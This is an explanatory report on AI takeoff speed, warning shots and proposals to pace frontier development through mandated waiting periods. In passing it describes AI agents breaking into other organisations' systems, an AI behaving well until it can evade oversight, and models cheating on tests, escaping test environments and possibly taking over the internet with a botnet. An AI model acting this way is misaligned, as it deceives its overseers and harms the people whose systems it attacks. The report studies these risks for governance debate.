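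The 2026 incidents support the premise about faults, because models broke into other organisations' systems while still too weak to cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treated the attack on Hugging Face as such a warning. He argued that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

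But researchers can't learn much from systems that are too weak. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative. If he is right, extra time is most useful when AI is close to being dangerous, and a takeoff that started slowly and then sped up would provide most of its time while models were still too weak to learn much from.

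Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that early faults will be alarming enough to make people act. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might conclude that the model was too stupid to see through the trick and that they should build a smarter one.

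Their other objection is that developers can't learn enough from AI's faults to fix them. When an AI misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. More time would then produce more retraining but little more understanding. NASA's engineers, by contrast, understood every part of the Apollo 1 spacecraft. After a fire killed its crew during a rehearsal on the ground in 1967, they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Amodei in effect replies that researchers can now find out much more about what goes wrong inside an AI, but he hasn't shown that one or two extra years would be enough.

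A slow takeoff does not guarantee an early warning, because some faults might stay hidden. An AI that wanted something its developers would not allow would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with misbehaving. Its behavior could then change abruptly even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

People who expect warnings may treat their absence as proof of safety. Suppose developers think a new model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault. If weaker models would have revealed such a fault nine times out of ten, and they revealed nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have revealed it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 7%. A company that overestimated how often weaker models reveal such faults could release a dangerous model because it had seen no warning.

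The evidence so far shows that weaker systems can reveal faults such as cheating on tests and escaping from test environments. Whether much more capable systems will fail in the same ways is unknown, because nobody has built one and observed how it fails.

### Do small steps get a proper look?

Scientists have sometimes checked carefully before taking a single action that they could see might destroy the world. During the Second World War, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it was unlikely. Before the European laboratory CERN started its largest particle collider, physicists reviewed fears that it might destroy the Earth and found no basis for them. Both checks had a clear deadline, since they had to be done before the first bomb was detonated or the collider was switched on.

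If each new model in a slow takeoff is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may keep releasing models without ever stopping to reassess the risk. If a takeoff consists of 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%, but someone who judges each step separately never has to accept more than 1% at a time.

However, the historical examples are weaker than they look. The physicists' answers were reassuring, so we don't know whether either project would have stopped if the answers had been less clear. A better example is from 1974, when biologists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments until they could settle on safety rules. But a new technique prompted that pause, and the biologists didn't have to give up a commercial lead.

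Small steps also help engineers, who can reason more easily about a system that closely resembles one they already understand. The 18% figure is calculated as if nobody learns anything along the way. If the fifth step produced a frightening near miss and developers stopped there, they would avoid the risk of the remaining 15 steps.

In vision experiments, people overlooked gradual changes, and NASA excused familiar damage to the shuttle. Both findings support the worry that warning signs are easier to miss or dismiss when change comes in small steps. AI companies' record is more mixed, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it seemed to be a minor update. A company can set a clear point for deciding whether to act by promising to test every model against the same limit, as long as it doesn't keep moving that limit.

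People may also check AI less as it improves. Chess players tend to assume that a much stronger opponent's obvious blunder is a trap, and hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic. During a slow takeoff, people would have years to get used to trusting AI, and many businesses would come to depend on it. Slowing or stopping it would then cost those businesses more, even if everyone could see the danger.

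Repeated false alarms are another concern. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's AI systems was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, names a general pattern after him, in which the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the concern is justified, people have learned to ignore it.

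A slow takeoff would leave more time for premature alarms, which could lead people to dismiss later warnings. But what happened in the autumn of 2026 doesn't fit that pattern well. Observers had dismissed AI's early attempts to escape in laboratory tests, yet when models broke into real companies, OpenAI paused training and members of Congress wrote bills. People can evidently take a familiar risk seriously again once it causes harm outside a laboratory.

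### What would make a warning lead to action?

Suddenness is only one of several things that help a warning change policy. The 2026 essay that described a frog-boiling effect lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot. The last column of the table is this report's assessment of how a slower takeoff would affect each condition, which the essay doesn't cover.

| Condition | What it requires | Effect of a slower takeoff |
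|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Helps, because people use imperfect systems for longer |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent a catastrophe | Helps |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Little effect |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Harms, if progress is smooth |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Harms, if each incident resembles the last |
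| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Little effect |
| Backlash | People want less AI development as a result, not more | Unclear, because they may depend on AI by then |
| Response available | Somebody has a suitable policy ready | Helps, because there is more time to prepare one |

An AI-assisted pandemic would easily meet the conditions for strong feeling and surprise. But scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI's help might look no different from a natural one. If the designer had spread the work across several accounts and models, AI companies' records might not reveal AI's role. Governments would also turn to AI to develop treatments, so the pandemic could increase support for AI development. Cyberattacks can also be hard to attribute. An attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and at the time of the essay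 nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part.

The essay concludes that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, given that it met the others, it would meet all of them only about 17% of the time. That calculation is too pessimistic if some conditions are helpful but not necessary. The essay also says that society might wake up without a sudden event, but that this would be much harder.

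Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even clear warnings will lead to action, and they point to the gain-of-function research that continued after COVID-19. Proponents of the opposing theory of warning shots, who think leaders can act without a catastrophe, reject this kind of comparison. They argue that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before dealing with other hazards, because those hazards didn't clearly threaten the politicians' own lives. Politicians might treat AI more like a possible war with a rival power.

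Nuclear weapons are the theory's best example, but they only partly support it. The United States and the Soviet Union both said after the Second World War that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details and built thousands of warheads instead. Their leaders understood the danger, but each feared the other would gain an advantage. If AI leaders behaved similarly, a slow takeoff would give them more time both to negotiate and to race.

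Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, worry less about the speed of capability gains because they think there will be time to act even if those gains are fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Companies, regulators and users can therefore intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects on society.

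AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The summer's break-ins are also a problem for their view, because companies were still testing most of the models involved internally. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent tools and internet access is a kind of deployment. But then deployment can begin before any customer or regulator has seen the model, and outsiders' chances to intervene come too late.

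### Slow and smooth, or slow with steps?

A takeoff's average speed and the size of its steps have different effects, as the earlier alarm model can show. In the table, capability becomes dangerous at level 4, an effective response takes 12 months, and people become alarmed when capability is 1 unit above its average over roughly the past year.

| Takeoff | How capability rises | Alarm | Danger | Time to respond |
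|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 0.08 every month | Never | Month 50 | None |
| Slow, with yearly steps | 0.96 at the end of every year | Month 24 | Month 60 | 36 months |
| Slow, with one huge step | 4.8 at the end of the fifth year | Month 60 | Month 60 | None |
| Fast and smooth | 0.3 every month | Month 4 | Month 13 | 9 months |
| Fast, with quarterly steps | 0.9 every three months | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |

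Only the slow takeoff with yearly steps leaves enough time to act. The smooth version has the same average speed but never alarms anyone. One huge step certainly alarms people, but only when the danger has already arrived. The fast takeoffs alarm people early but still leave three months less than needed. The long flat periods between yearly steps contribute to their advantage by delaying the danger ten months, but that accounts for only part of the 36 months.

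Past AI advances loosely fit this picture, since governments reacted more to ChatGPT and Claude Mythos Preview than to the faster but smoother progress that began in late 2024. But a visible jump in capability can also speed up AI development, as ChatGPT did.

A government could help people see smooth progress in steps without anyone having to build a more dangerous model. It could publish a yearly comparison between the newest models and those of 2023, or a yes-or-no record of which dangerous tasks models have completed, like the record of whether the lake froze.

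The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI suddenly takes over, from an accumulative one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have managed brings it down. Even a visible jump in AI capability might not reveal this danger, because the danger depends on how the harms combine.

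A slower rise in capability could even make an accumulative catastrophe more likely, if it gave the harms longer to build up, but it would also give governments longer to repair the damage. Governments would learn little about the state of society from testing the newest model, so they would have to measure it against a fixed baseline, for example by tracking how often people fall for AI-assisted fraud.

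### Choosing the speed

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted to be able to choose the speed of takeoff. In July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They disagreed among themselves about much else, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

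Their reason was that no company or country wants to slow down alone, which Axios likened to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3. An enforceable agreement to slow down would solve the problem, but each company would need a way to check that the other was complying.

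In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards such an agreement. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because the law makes some kinds of cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei believed that one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them to make AI safer.

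In a second essay, published on 30 November, he proposed a speed limit, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. After a company trained a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait itself. It had also delayed one large training run by six weeks, the focus of Lotz's (2026) report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

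Amodei still opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### How much time would a wait buy?

A company that waits 60 days doesn't lose 60 days of progress, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. As long as the company needs more than 60 days to build the next model, the time it loses is

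time lost = wait × (1 − old model's research speed / new model's research speed)

If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 60-day wait delays the company's research by 30 days. If it would make research only 25% faster, the delay is 12 days. These delays add up with each new model, so the total can exceed 60 days.

Two estimates of the total use a detailed takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), while Lifland's estimate covers two earlier milestones.

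| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes. Because both groups used the same takeoff model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

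All of these delays fall well short of the one or two years Amodei hoped for. A delay of 126 days would cover less than a quarter of the 18 months most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would need. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to about 50 km/h, when the safe course was to stop, but he revised the figure to 85 km/h after reading the second essay.

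Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if China refused to cooperate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough.

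Other critics think even a modest slowdown is too much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His argument is strongest against a long pause by one country. A wait of two or three months might use up only part of America's lead, and Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But the United States would lose more of its lead if the wait applied to every model for several years.

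David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, raised a different objection when he asked why AI companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. Bolt (2026) reported this with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's pauses show that a company can do something alone, but the prisoner's dilemma explains why it may not do much. The main sponsors of three state AI safety laws took an intermediate position in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

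Sacks also objected to the cost of Amodei's November plan, which would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that the threshold would burden smaller developers and help the richest ones. Congress could address that objection by raising the threshold while keeping the wait.

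Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, with downsides such as inequality (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient. Their warning applies more to a long pause than to a 60-day wait, which could help reduce uncertainty if evaluators used it to study the new model.

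If companies waited before using each significantly better model for further research, the wait could also divide smooth progress into visible steps. It would begin on a known date, once the model was finished, and end with a decision about whether to use the model for that research. Evaluators could publish their findings before the decision, giving officials and the public a regular occasion to consider the risk.

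Whether this worked would depend on how the rule defined "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If the rule instead compared each model with the one before it, a company could release eight models in a row, each 10% better than the last, and more than double its AI's capability without ever having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one to complete a full wait would prevent this.
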